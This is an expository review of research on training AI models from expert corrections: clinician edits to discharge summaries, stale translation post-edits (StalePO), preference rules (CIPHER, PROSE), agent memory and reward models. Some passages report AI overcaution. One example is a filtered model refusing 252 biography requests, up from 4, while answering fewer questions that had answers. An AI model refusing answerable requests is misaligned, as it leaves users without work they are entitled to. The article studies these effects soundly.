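| Edit | Clinical? | Grounded? | General or personal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "50 mg once daily" becomes "25 mg twice daily", as on the ward list in the model's input | Yes | Yes | General |
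| The same change, based on a talk in the corridor | Yes | No | General |
| "twice daily" becomes "BID" | No | Does not apply | Personal |
| The doctor adds a minor detail from the notes about an earlier dose | Yes | Yes | Probably personal |

The language model GPT-5.5 sorts the edits. It reads the draft, the edited version and all the patient's earlier notes, and lists every atomic edit with the exact wording before and after. It then answers the questions for each edit and gives reasons. To revert an unwanted edit, GPT-5.5 removes any text the clinician inserted and restores any text they deleted or replaced. It also repairs any sentences that this breaks, although skipping the repairs made little difference to the results.

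The researchers train on a version of the summary that keeps only the usable edits. One filter reverts only the ungrounded edits, and a stricter one also reverts the personal ones.

Reverting has a drawback that the researchers don't discuss. If the doctor changed the metoprolol line because of the conversation in the corridor, reverting the edit puts "50 mg once daily" back into the training target, although the doctor knew it was wrong. The target is still faithful to the notes if that dose came from the old clinic letter, but if the model made it up, training would reward the invention. Leaving the line out of the training loss would be safer.

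### Raw against filtered edits

Jeong and colleagues trained on simulated edits, which they built from 5,821 admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. For each admission, a clinician had written a "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. Three small open-weight models, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, drafted their own versions from the earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the clinician's version, first in content and then in style.

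GPT-5.5 edited these drafts in place of clinicians, but the facts it added came from real summaries, whose writers had information that the available records lacked. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) point out in *VeriFact* that MIMIC-III lacks notes from outpatient clinics and from hospital units other than intensive care. The clinicians who wrote the summaries could read those notes and talk to patients and colleagues. GPT-5.5 classed about 28% of the simulated edits to Llama's drafts as ungrounded.

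Nurse practitioners checked 25 of the simulated edits and found them all reasonable. In 21 cases the edit matched the content of the clinician's summary, and the other four changed no clinical content. This shows that individual edits are plausible, but probably not that a clinician would make so many. The edits almost tripled the average length of Qwen's drafts, from 107 words to 305, and it is hard to imagine a busy doctor adding that much. Raw edits from real clinicians might therefore do less damage than these did.

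The sorting was less reliable than the simulation. GPT-5.5's labels for whether an edit was clinical matched the experts' in 18 of 24 cases. Its labels for whether an edit was grounded matched those of clinicians from Chung and colleagues in 75% to 80% of cases, depending on which model had written the draft. Its labels for whether an edit was general or personal matched the experts' in only 13 of 25 cases, about the rate expected by chance. The experts were unanimous on only 16 of those 25.

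The table shows how Qwen scored on three measures, each from 0 to 1, as the researchers reverted more of the ungrounded edits before training. The first measure is the overlap in clinical terms between Qwen's summary and the clinician's. The second is the share of Qwen's claims that follow from the notes, and the third is a rating of its summary's accuracy.

| Training | Overlap with clinician's summary | Claims supported by notes | Accuracy rating |
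|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.253 | 0.900 | 0.599 |
| Raw edited versions | 0.380 | 0.753 | 0.236 |
| 30% of ungrounded edits reverted | 0.382 | 0.783 | 0.303 |
| 50% reverted | 0.372 | 0.811 | 0.349 |
| 75% reverted | 0.376 | 0.828 | 0.429 |
| All reverted | 0.371 | 0.880 | 0.580 |

Training on the raw edits made Qwen's summaries much more like a clinician's, but about a quarter of their claims had no support in the notes, compared with a tenth before. On the accuracy rating's original 1-to-5 scale, Qwen fell from 3.39 to 1.94, Llama from 2.92 to 1.95, and Gemma from 2.32 to 2.14. Reverting the ungrounded edits restored nearly all of Qwen's lost accuracy and kept almost all of the gain in overlap. Qwen's summaries were also twice as long after training (220 words against 109), which left more room for unsupported claims.

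Eight nurse practitioners compared summaries from the trained models with the untrained model's for ten admissions. They judged the summaries from the model trained on raw edits to be less well grounded for eight of the ten. With the ungrounded edits reverted, one summary was worse, six were equal and three were better. With the personal edits reverted as well, four were worse, one was equal and five were better. Ten admissions are too few to rank the two filters, but training on raw edits clearly made the summaries less well grounded.

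There is little reason to use the stricter filter. It gave Qwen and Llama their highest groundedness scores, but their summaries overlapped less with the clinicians'. Since GPT-5.5 could hardly distinguish personal edits from general ones, the filter must have discarded many edits that most clinicians would have wanted.

The results with GPT-5.5 may overstate how well the method works, because GPT-5.5 also wrote the simulated edits and might easily recognise its own changes. When the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to sort and revert the edits instead, Qwen's share of supported claims reached only 0.835 and its accuracy rating only 0.463. These scores are still far better than those from training on raw edits, and they may be closer to what a developer could expect with edits by real clinicians.

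Jeong and colleagues also trained the models on summaries that clinicians had written themselves, without an AI draft. All three models became less grounded on every measure. So models become less grounded by imitating people who knew more than the model, whether those people edited a draft or wrote the text themselves. A hospital that trained a model on its archive of signed summaries would have the same problem, and it would have no drafts to revert to.

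### When the model has outgrown the correction

Now suppose the hospital has replaced its model, and the new one writes "Continue metoprolol 25 mg twice daily after discharge (ward list; an older clinic letter gives 50 mg once daily)". The doctor's stored correction has the right dose but doesn't mention the letter. A model trained to imitate the correction would learn to drop a useful warning. The record has become a stale correction, meaning one made to the output of an older model than the one now in training.

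Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *StalePO*. At Amazon, paying translators to post-edit again after every model change would cost too much. The researchers wanted to improve GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but the post-edits they had were corrections to the output of older, weaker translation systems.

Post-editors fix what is wrong and leave the rest, so their text stays close to the draft. The researchers measured this on 24,220 English–Hindi segments (sentences or short passages). The post-edit was closer to the old system's translation in 55.3% of cases and closer to the new model's in 23.7%, and the rest were ties. Translations written from scratch would have allowed a cleaner comparison, but the obvious explanation is that editors anchored on the draft.

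As a result, a post-edit can be worse overall than what the new model writes and still be right about something, which here was mainly style. The Hindi style guide calls for everyday words, including borrowed English ones, such as "entar" for "enter" instead of the formal "darj". Post-editors had been moving the old systems' stiff Hindi toward this style, though they often stopped short of the guide's standard. The researchers used a language model to select post-edits that made the style more modern or tidied the punctuation. They wanted the new model to learn from the direction of these edits without copying the edited text.

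DPO can't do this reliably, because it may widen the gap between the two texts by making the outdated post-edit more likely. StalePO (short for stale preference optimisation) uses a different loss. In the notation used earlier, with b for a translation that the new model wrote before training, it is:

L = σ(r(y′)) − σ(r(y′) − r(y)) + λ × max(0, log [π₀(b | x) / π(b | x)])

Here r is a score for each text, based on the same log-ratio as in DPO, and λ sets the weight of the last term.

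The first two terms lower the scores of both old texts, and lower the draft's score more than the post-edit's. If the post-edit scores +1 and the draft scores −1, these terms give 0.731 − 0.881 = −0.150. If the scores are −1 and −3, they give 0.269 − 0.881 = −0.612, which is better because it is lower. DPO's loss would be 0.127 in both cases because it depends only on the gap between the scores, which is 2. StalePO is designed to produce likelihood displacement, which is an unwanted side effect of DPO.

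The last term protects what the new model already does well. If the model's own earlier translation b becomes half as likely as before, the penalty is λ log 2, or about 0.69λ. If b stays as likely or becomes more likely, the penalty is zero.

The remaining part of the method is a term in r that discourages the model from drifting at individual tokens. A text's log-ratio adds up the changes at all its tokens, so a large rise in one place can hide a large fall in another. The lost probability might also shift to a few words the model favours. StalePO therefore uses KL divergence to measure how much the trained and frozen models' probabilities differ across every possible next token at each position, and sums the results. It adds a fraction α of this sum to the log-ratio before multiplying by β.

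### Better style, less accuracy

Dhaipule and colleagues evaluated the method with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an LLM judge. It checked each translation for seven things, including style, accuracy, fluency and correct terminology. The table shows the percentage-point change after training in the share of English–Hindi segments that passed. For the last row, professional translators judged 2,000 segments.

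| Method | Style | Accuracy | Fluency | All seven checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the post-edits | +2.0 | +1.5 | +12.1 | +1.8 |
| DPO | +1.0 | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Downward push only | +2.3 | −1.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Downward push and anchor | +15.4 | −6.4 | +16.9 | +7.4 |
| StalePO | +20.9 | −5.4 | +16.5 | +14.9 |
| StalePO, judged by translators | +15.9 | −3.5 | +37.3 | +13.8 |

Plain DPO brought no improvement, even though the researchers had picked the post-edits for their style. SFT on the post-edits improved fluency but hardly improved style. For English–Turkish, where they used 10,000 unselected post-edits, StalePO raised the share of translations that passed all seven checks by 4.6 percentage points, while DPO lowered it by 0.2. No translators checked the Turkish results.

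None of the method's three parts did much alone, but the downward push and the anchor together brought half the gain. The researchers therefore overstate their results when they write that all three parts are jointly necessary.

The loss of accuracy in Hindi is the main reason for caution. According to the researchers, the model simplified translations where it shouldn't have. The translators traced most of the loss to minor cases of untranslated text, while mistranslations and omissions hardly changed. Perhaps the model learned to favor borrowed English words and used them too often. A shopping site may be able to accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for better style, but a hospital could hardly do so.

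Other facts about the experiment make the gain hard to interpret. Amazon's policy prevented the researchers from publishing absolute pass rates, so readers can't tell whether the 14.9-point gain was from about 30% to 45% or from about 80% to 95%. Each result comes from a single training run. The researchers also didn't compare StalePO with training on a small number of fresh post-edits, the alternative a developer would most like to know about.

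The method is unsuitable when the old corrections are better than the new model's output in every respect, because the developer should then simply train the model to imitate them. It is also unsuitable when they are worse in every respect, because the model has nothing to learn from them. The developer could check this cheaply by showing experts a few hundred old corrections beside the new model's outputs, without saying which is which, and asking about accuracy, style and fluency separately.

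### Why old post-edits make poor yardsticks

Translation companies also use post-edits as references for scoring new systems. BLEU, a common measure, counts the words and short phrases that a translation shares with the reference. On the Hindi test, SFT raised BLEU from 37.4 to 45.8, while StalePO lowered it to 36.4, the worst result of any method. StalePO also came last on COMET, which uses a trained model to score translations. Yet its translations passed all seven checks far more often than those of any other method.

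The reason is that the references still contain much of the old system's wording. A translation that uses "entar", as the style guide requires, loses points if the post-edit uses "darj". The SFT model scored well because it had been trained to reproduce post-edits like these. A developer who chose between the models by BLEU would have picked the SFT model and missed most of the improvement.

Jeong and colleagues found something similar, even though they had removed all unsupported claims from the reference summaries used to measure overlap. Qwen's overlap was as high after training on raw edits as after training on filtered ones. Overlap rises when a model gets things right but may not fall when it makes things up, so they recommend accepting a gain in overlap only if groundedness doesn't fall.

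### What a filter throws away

The case for filtering is strong when an edit adds a fact the model couldn't have known. But Jeong and colleagues' definition of an ungrounded edit also covers the clinician's own judgement. Suppose a doctor adds "check heart rate in one week" because metoprolol can slow the heart. If the check isn't in the notes, GPT-5.5 may class the edit as unsupported and revert it. Yet a model could learn from the edit, since the notes list metoprolol and the rest is the kind of medical knowledge that justifies paying a doctor to make corrections.

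It might be better to ask whether a competent colleague with only the model's input could have made the same edit. That is harder to judge than whether the notes contain a statement, and experts don't always agree even on that. When Chung and colleagues asked clinicians whether a patient's notes supported individual claims, they agreed on 88.5% of claims from AI-written summaries, but only 73.3% of claims from summaries by other clinicians.

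The clinical experiment would probably not have revealed such a loss. The references used to measure overlap no longer contained claims that the notes didn't support, so leaving out a doctor's sensible additions didn't lower a model's overlap score.

Research on general knowledge gives clearer evidence of the harm filtering can do. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) filtered the answers used to fine-tune a model, removing facts the model hadn't already learned. For each factual claim, another model wrote five questions, and the model to be trained answered each one twice. The researchers kept the claim only if answers to at least two questions supported it and answers to no more than two contradicted it. About 79% of the claims passed.

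They then asked the trained Qwen 3 4B for biographies of 500 people. The share of claims that were supported rose from 36.0% with ordinary fine-tuning to 56.2% with the filtered model. But the filtered model refused to answer 252 times instead of 4, and the total number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561.

In a separate test, Becker and colleagues varied how many of the training facts the model already knew, while keeping the number of training examples the same. In the biographies, 51.8% of claims were supported when the model knew all the facts, 39.5% when it knew half and 39.1% when it knew none. A filter that let through half of the unknown facts might therefore have been nearly useless. In Jeong and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, every further batch of reverted edits helped, so it is unclear how good a filter has to be in general.

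*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) suggests that new facts cause errors by interfering with similar ones the model already stores. A model that learned that an invented city, "Bergadena", is in Greece began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same thing about a meaningless code, "Loc_fcfb42", had no such effect. Developers can penalise changes in the model's other outputs or freeze some of its weights instead of filtering the facts. These methods protect what the model has already learned, but they can't supply information it was never given, such as what a patient said in the corridor.

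### Giving the model what the expert had

Supplying the missing information is often better than discarding the edit. If the developer adds the ward list to the model's input, the doctor's correction becomes grounded and teaches the model to read the list. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* found that students learned better from teachers whose information was closer to their own, and a developer can narrow that gap by giving the model more of what the expert sees. The clinicians whom Guo and colleagues interviewed also gave the software's lack of patient information as a reason for editing, and the study recommends closer integration with patients' records.

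A developer can use ungrounded edits to decide which documents to give the model. If many of them correct doses, and doctors usually get the doses from a pharmacy list, the model needs that list. A doctor could name the source in a word or two while making the correction. For training, the developer would have to use the list as it stood when the model wrote the draft, because a later version might already contain the doctor's correction.

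Some edits may look ungrounded only because software searched too few documents. Chung and colleagues built a system that retrieves facts from a patient's record and checks claims against them. Its verdicts matched clinicians' more often when it retrieved more facts, and when it searched the whole record rather than only the current admission.

Adding more input gives the software access to more private data, and the documents may exceed the model's input limit. Jeong and colleagues had to leave out admissions whose notes were too long, which left 4,775 training examples for Llama but only 3,302 for Qwen. More documents also bring more contradictions, like the one between the clinic letter and the ward list.

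Some information is never written down. If only the patient knows the dose, the best line the model can write is "Confirm the metoprolol dose with the patient". The doctor's edit doesn't contain that line, so someone has to write it, or software has to insert it wherever it finds a fact with no source. Becker and colleagues similarly replaced an answer with a refusal when filtering left too little of it. On one test, their model declined 79.1% of unanswerable questions, compared with 50.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, but it also declined more questions that had an answer. In a discharge summary, an unnecessary request to confirm a dose takes the doctor a few seconds, while an invented dose can end up in the copy the patient takes home.

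## Turning corrections into written instructions and memory

A developer can also use a correction without training the model. After the doctor fixes the metoprolol line, the software could add a sentence to the prompt for later summaries, such as "If the ward list and an older letter disagree about a dose, use the ward list". The extra sentence changes the model's next-token probabilities without changing its weights.

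Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, give two reasons for turning corrections into written instructions instead of training on them. Training a separate model for every user is expensive, and further training can undo the safety properties that a developer tested before release.

### How CIPHER learns from edits

Gao and colleagues call their general setting PRELUDE. In each round a user asks for a text, a model drafts it, and the user edits the draft to suit preferences that the model can't see. The goal is to keep the total amount of editing low. Their method, CIPHER, works as follows:

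1. It converts the new context, such as an article to summarise, into a vector and finds the most similar contexts in its memory (one or five of them).
2. It retrieves the preference stored with each, a short phrase such as "bullet points, brief". If it retrieves five, a language model combines them into one.
3. The language model writes a draft with that phrase in its prompt.
4. The user edits the draft.
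5. If the user changed more than a set amount, the language model compares the two versions and describes in a short phrase what the user seems to prefer. Otherwise CIPHER keeps the phrase from step 3, because a model asked to explain an edit that never happened would conclude that the user has no preferences.
6. It stores the phrase with the context's vector.

Misra and colleagues later reused the two tasks from this experiment. GPT-4 wrote the drafts and also simulated the user, whose hidden preferences differed for each of five kinds of article and four kinds of email. The table shows how many tokens the user changed over 200 rounds.

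| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, combining five preferences | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preferences in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about a third on summaries and two thirds on emails. On summaries, applying one inferred preference to every kind of article was worse than learning nothing, so where a system applies a rule matters a great deal. CIPHER still did far worse than a model that knew the true preferences. Most of its failures came from step 5, where the model often missed preferences such as short sentences.

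These savings may not carry over to real users. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested two simpler methods without retrieval. One put past edits in the prompt, and the other kept a running list of inferred preferences. When GPT-4o played the user, both methods reduced editing after a single round. With 30 people, past edits brought no significant improvement. The running list seemed to help, but all eight people in that group had mostly deleted sentences, and Gröner and Chiou concluded that neither method was worth its cost. The study was small and excluded more than half of the people who finished it, but its explanation is plausible: GPT-4o edits in a more extreme and consistent style than people do, so its preferences are easier to infer.

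### Raw examples or written rules

Gao and colleagues found that inferred preferences worked better than raw edits, but a later experiment found the opposite. In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) criticised PRELUDE because its hidden preferences overlapped ("short", "brief" or "concise" appeared in four of the five sets for summaries) and some matched what the model did anyway. They wrote new preferences and had the simulated user write each text from scratch, so the model's draft could not influence it.

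The PROSE method drafts a text using its current description of the user, compares the draft with the user's own text, and revises the description up to five times. It then splits the description into parts and drops any part that the user's other texts don't support. An LLM judge scored how well new texts matched the user's hidden preferences, from −2 to 2. Averaged over four models, CIPHER scored 0.14, PROSE 1.07, raw examples alone 1.37, and PROSE combined with raw examples 1.49.

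The two results are hard to compare. The methods tested against CIPHER had to find relevant edits among mixed kinds of article, while in the PROSE test the system was told which user and topic each example came from. The PROSE examples were also the user's own writing instead of edited drafts. With GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, PROSE and raw examples scored almost the same (1.35 and 1.32). Raw examples were better at conveying a format, such as a tweet, and descriptions were better at conveying a tone, such as "be sharply critical".

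For a hospital, the practical differences probably matter more than these scores. PROSE's descriptions took about a tenth as many prompt tokens as the examples. A doctor can read a one-line rule in seconds and delete it if it is wrong, while forty old summaries are hard to check and contain other patients' data. But a stored example preserves the actual edit, which a rule may describe incorrectly, and it is easy to withdraw. If a model merges five corrections into one rule and a doctor later retracts one of them, the rule may stay in use unless the system tracks which corrections it came from. So it makes sense to keep the original records, even if only the rules go into the prompt.

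### What the metoprolol edit could teach

A language model asked to turn the doctor's edit of the metoprolol line into a rule could write any of these:

| Rule | Applies to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "This patient takes metoprolol 25 mg twice daily" | One patient | Right until a doctor changes the dose |
| "Write metoprolol as 25 mg twice daily" | One drug | Wrong for every patient on another dose |
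| "Split the daily dose in two" | All drugs | Wrong for any drug that patients take once a day |
| "If the ward list and an older letter disagree, use the ward list and mention the letter" | All doses | Usually right |

All four rules in the table fit the edit. When CIPHER infers a preference, it shows the model the draft and the edited version but not the source document. That is enough to infer a preference for bullet points, but to find the last rule, the model would also need the ward list, the letter and preferably the doctor's written reason. Retrieval by similarity makes the drug rule especially dangerous, because the notes most similar to this patient's will often belong to someone else who takes metoprolol.

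Even the last rule has exceptions, such as when a doctor deliberately changes a dose on the day of discharge. The first rule is a fact about the patient and belongs in the patient's record, where the staff will update it.

A rule learned from corrections can cause many errors if it is applied too widely. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about a table of cancer trials. When an answer isn't in the table, such as which class a drug belongs to, the system can write a short program to derive it and reuse that program later. The researchers simulated corrections to 299 answers by supplying the reference values. On 1,201 other questions, the F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missing values, rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. For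 questions about dosing schedules, it rose from 21.0% to 93.1%. But for 17 questions about one class of cancer drugs, F1 fell from 100% to 5.9% because the system reused a rule it had learned for a neighbouring group of questions. Roy Choudhury and colleagues therefore want an expert to approve every learned rule.

Software can do some of the checking first. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) recommends testing a lesson on other cases before storing it, since a lesson that helps in its original case can do harm in others. Narrowing the lesson's scope sometimes fixes the problem. A hospital could test the drug rule on past summaries of other metoprolol patients, where it would soon fail.

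Counting how often a system has inferred a rule is a poor substitute for such a test. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes an agent that fetched lists one page at a time. Many of its past tasks had produced the rule that it should stop once a page held fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the real one was 5, so it stopped after the first page. If most of a ward's patients took 25 mg twice daily, a system would likewise infer the wrong metoprolol rule many times.

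### Do agents follow the rules they store?

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with real corrections in *TellOnce*. They collected 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents and found 142 cases where the person corrected an agent, for example for leaving temporary files behind. They then gave six models 19 tasks where the same preferences applied, without repeating the corrections.

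| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with a check for each | 70.1% |

Even with the rules in the prompt, the agents broke nearly half of the preferences. Some repeated a rule in their plan and then failed to apply it. Checks helped because they tested what the agents did.

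TellOnce automates this. A language model decides whether a correction should apply beyond the current task and writes a rule with its scope and exceptions. The system then tries to build a check, which may be a small program or a question for an LLM judge, and uses it only if the check classifies a set of example cases correctly. In a test with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Luna violated preferences in 49.8% of its responses when given the relevant rules as text and in 34.7% with the full system. In a hospital, such a check could compare every dose in a draft with the ward list.

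In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how much more an agent improves when it sees corrections than when it learns only whether it succeeded. Their company makes the memory system they tested. The agent attempted 97 banking tasks four times each, and after each attempt it wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, then do that". With Mistral Large, rules based only on success or failure raised the success rate to 1.6 times that of an agent without memory. Also showing the agent the correct actions after a failure raised it to 2.6 times. The corrections came from the benchmark's answers, and the agent repeated the same tasks, so a rule could simply record the solution. Even so, the agent solved only 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory.

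Bugbot, the code reviewer from the AI code editor company Cursor, learns rules from feedback. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao explains that it turns programmers' reactions and replies, along with human reviewers' comments, into candidate rules. Bugbot activates a rule as supporting evidence builds up and can disable one that keeps drawing negative reactions. Users can also edit or delete rules. More than 110,000 code repositories had turned the feature on, producing over 44,000 rules, so many repositories had none. Programmers now fix nearly 80% of the bugs Bugbot reports, up from 52% in July 2025, but Zhao credits that rise to earlier offline experiments, so it isn't evidence that the rules work.

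### Old rules, conflicting rules and too many rules

A stored rule can become wrong when circumstances change. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, tested agents on simulated household tasks and then changed the users' preferences. An agent that could ask questions before acting, but received no corrections afterwards, succeeded on 35.7% of tasks, compared with 44.8% for an agent with no memory. The first agent stopped asking because its notes seemed to already contain the answer. Agents that received corrections after their mistakes reached 68.3%. In a shopping test, however, the agent that only asked questions still did better than the one without memory (56.0% against 27.0%).

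When one user changes their mind, the newest correction should usually replace the older ones. This policy works badly when two experts disagree, because whoever edited last would set the rule for both. The three professional writers who each handled the same phrase differently would keep overwriting each other's corrections. A system could store style preferences separately for each person and ask a senior colleague to settle clinical disagreements. It can also avoid some conflicts by not keeping every correction. *MindMemOS* (2026), for example, describes a memory system that excludes corrections relevant only to the current task.

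The store of lessons also grows. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) caps it at 200 lessons, merges near-duplicates and adds only the five most relevant lessons to a prompt. It also counts how often each lesson preceded a success or a failure, and gives less weight to lessons that repeatedly precede failures. In a hospital, this method could wrongly reduce the weight of a rule about a dangerous drug, because the rule may come up mostly in difficult cases that go badly for other reasons.

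### Moving a comment into the weights

A comment in the prompt helps the model only while it stays in the prompt. Self-distillation trains the model to behave as if the comment were still there. The model with the comment in its prompt is the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. The student writes a draft, and the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at each point in that draft. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

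Suppose the comment is "Use the ward list for doses". After "Continue metoprolol", the student gives "50" a probability of 0.6, "25" 0.3 and everything else 0.1. With the comment, the teacher gives them 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 (all invented numbers). The KL divergence from the teacher to the student is then:

0.6 log(0.6/0.05) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.9) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.05) = 1.23

Where the comment makes no difference, as with the words "Continue metoprolol", the two sets of probabilities are nearly equal and the loss is close to zero. Training therefore concentrates on the dose, even though nobody marked it as the error.

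*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses a variant in which the model reads the comment, writes a second attempt, and then learns to produce that version on the first try. This requires an extra draft for every example.

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that a critique of each step in the model's reasoning beat showing the teacher a reference solution by 5.27 percentage points. A reference solution differs from the model's attempt in wording and approach throughout, so it pushes the model to change even the correct steps. By the same logic, a doctor's remark about one dose might be a better training signal than a complete rewrite of the summary.

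In most of this research, though, models write the comments. Kara and Ersoy used a separate critic model, *MulFeRL* (2026) used GPT-4o, and *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini's comments with the student model's own.

Cursor used the method to train its coding model Composer 2.5. A coding session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a single reward at the end gives little information about one bad step. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the team inserts a short hint at the point where the model went wrong and trains the student on that turn only, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. In the published example, the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, and the hint is a reminder with a list of the available tools. Software could generate such a reminder. Cursor writes only that "we construct a short hint" and doesn't specify whether people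 or models do this. It also publishes no comparison of results with and without the hints. Composer 2.5 is therefore not evidence that the method works with experts' comments.

Experts' comments would also need the same filtering as their edits, since a remark such as "The patient told me it's 25 mg twice daily" would again teach the model to guess the dose. A mistaken comment is much harder to remove from the weights than from a prompt. It would be safer to put a new rule in the prompt first, where a doctor can delete it, and train on it only after it has worked for many patients.

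## Training critics, editors and reward models on expert comments

Experts can comment on only a small share of what a model writes. A hospital's model might draft 2,000 summaries a week when its doctors have time to comment on only 50 (invented figures). Developers can use the 50 summaries with comments to train a critic, which comments on new drafts; an editor, which revises drafts in line with comments; or a reward model, which scores drafts. Any of these can process all 2,000 summaries, but none will match the doctors' judgment exactly.

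### Comments from one group, edits from another

For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA recruited over 7,000 annotators in more than 80 countries to comment on various language models' answers to real users' questions. Annotators with a relevant degree or work experience handled the questions on science and programming. Three to five people each wrote 2 to 10 sentences about an answer, starting with how helpful it was, and the researchers kept the comments from the three who agreed most closely.

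Other annotators then edited the answers using these comments. At first, many of them ignored the comments and changed whatever they disliked. The researchers had annotators redo those tasks and kept the failed edits as negative examples. The researchers skipped answers that most annotators called perfectly helpful, because they needed no editing, and answers that most called not helpful, because they needed rewriting from scratch. The collection has comments on 81,642 answers and edits of 14,461.

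Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.3 70B as a critic and another as an editor. The editor returned about 30% of answers unchanged, probably because human edits leave most of a text alone, so a model can predict most tokens correctly by copying. The researchers then trained a reward model to prefer good edits to both failed edits and unchanged answers, and reinforcement learning with this reward model stopped the editor from copying.

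The table shows how the critic and editor affected the scores of another model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. LLM judges scored the answers on AlpacaEval, which has mostly easy questions, and Arena Hard, which has difficult ones.

| Treatment of the answers | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Trained critic and trained editor | 62.8 | 87.0 |
| The same, without RL for the editor | 64.4 | 86.4 |
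| Trained critic, but the original model edits | 66.2 | 85.4 |
| The original model comments and edits | 64.6 | 84.6 |
| Trained editor without comments or RL | 67.4 | 84.5 |

Every kind of editing helped on easy questions, where the editor did best without comments. The trained critic and editor together did best on hard questions. Arena Hard scores have a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so many of those differences could be due to chance. The benefit was much clearer for a weaker model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose Arena Hard score rose from 62.4 to 74.8.

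The researchers then generated more drafts, comments and edits for the Arena Hard questions. When this produced several finished answers, a separate reward model picked one.

| What increased from 2 to 16 | Score with 2 | Score with 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts, without comments or edits | 86.4 | 88.5 |
| Drafts, each with comments and an edit | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| Useful comments per draft | 87.0 | 89.0 |
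| Edits per set of comments | 88.4 | 89.6 |

Many of the critic's comments only described the answer, so it had to write 64 comments to produce about 16 useful ones. The researchers identified the useful comments by searching for words such as "however" and "lack". Editing eight drafts, with 16 useful comments for each, gave a score of 91.0, compared with 88.5 for 16 unedited drafts, which took roughly the same computation. Using a better model to pick the final answer raised the score for edited drafts to 92.7.

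People checked the result on only 50 prompts, for which NVIDIA's own annotators compared the best system's answers with the original model's. They judged 16 of the best system's answers better, 7 worse and 21 about the same, and found the rest unusable. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would happen by chance about 9% of the time.

The problem of ungrounded edits can also affect critics, because the annotators could look facts up online, while the critics are given only the question and the answer.

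### A reward model from writers' edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used the professional writers' edits described earlier to build a reward model for writing quality. They trained it on 1,000 pairs of original and edited paragraphs to pick the edited one and to predict the scores from 1 to 10 that writers had given each paragraph. Their best model was based on ModernBERT-Large, which is far smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model they also tried.

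They tested it on 4,729 comparisons from five existing collections. The table shows how often it, two OpenAI models and Pangram (a program that detects AI-written text) chose the text that people had preferred.

| Comparisons | Reward model | o3 | GPT-4o | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI text against human text | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% | 100.0% |
| Long stories by people and AI | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% | 72.6% |
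| Other paragraphs from the editing project | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% | 56.5% |
| Human text against human text | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| AI answers rated by the public | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% | 48.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 64.3% | 40.9% | 65.0% |

The average probably overstates how good the reward model is. In the first collection it only had to recognise AI text, which Pangram did just as well, and the third came from the same project as its training data. On the other three, o3 averages 70.8% and the reward model 66.3%. The edits taught it to notice the typical faults of AI prose, which helps improve AI drafts, but there is little sign that it learned to judge good writing in general.

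The test with professional writers was closer to the reward model's intended use. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and versions of the same models fine-tuned on the writers' edits produced 20 revisions of each. Nine writers, three per set, then ranked the original draft, a random revision and the highest-reward revision without seeing the researchers' scores. The highest-reward revision had an average rank of 1.58, the random one 2.09 and the draft 2.26.

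Overall, the writers agreed with the reward model's preference 66% of the time. An individual writer agreed only 55% of the time when the two texts' scores differed by at most half a point, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. A developer could therefore use the model's preference when the score gap is large and pay writers to judge the close pairs.

### Faults made to order

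Developers can also ask an expert to introduce an error into a good text. A doctor could change "25 mg twice daily" to "50 mg twice daily" in a correct summary and write "This doubles the dose on the ward list". Developers then have the correct summary, a nearly correct one and a comment identifying the error, without waiting for a model to make that mistake.

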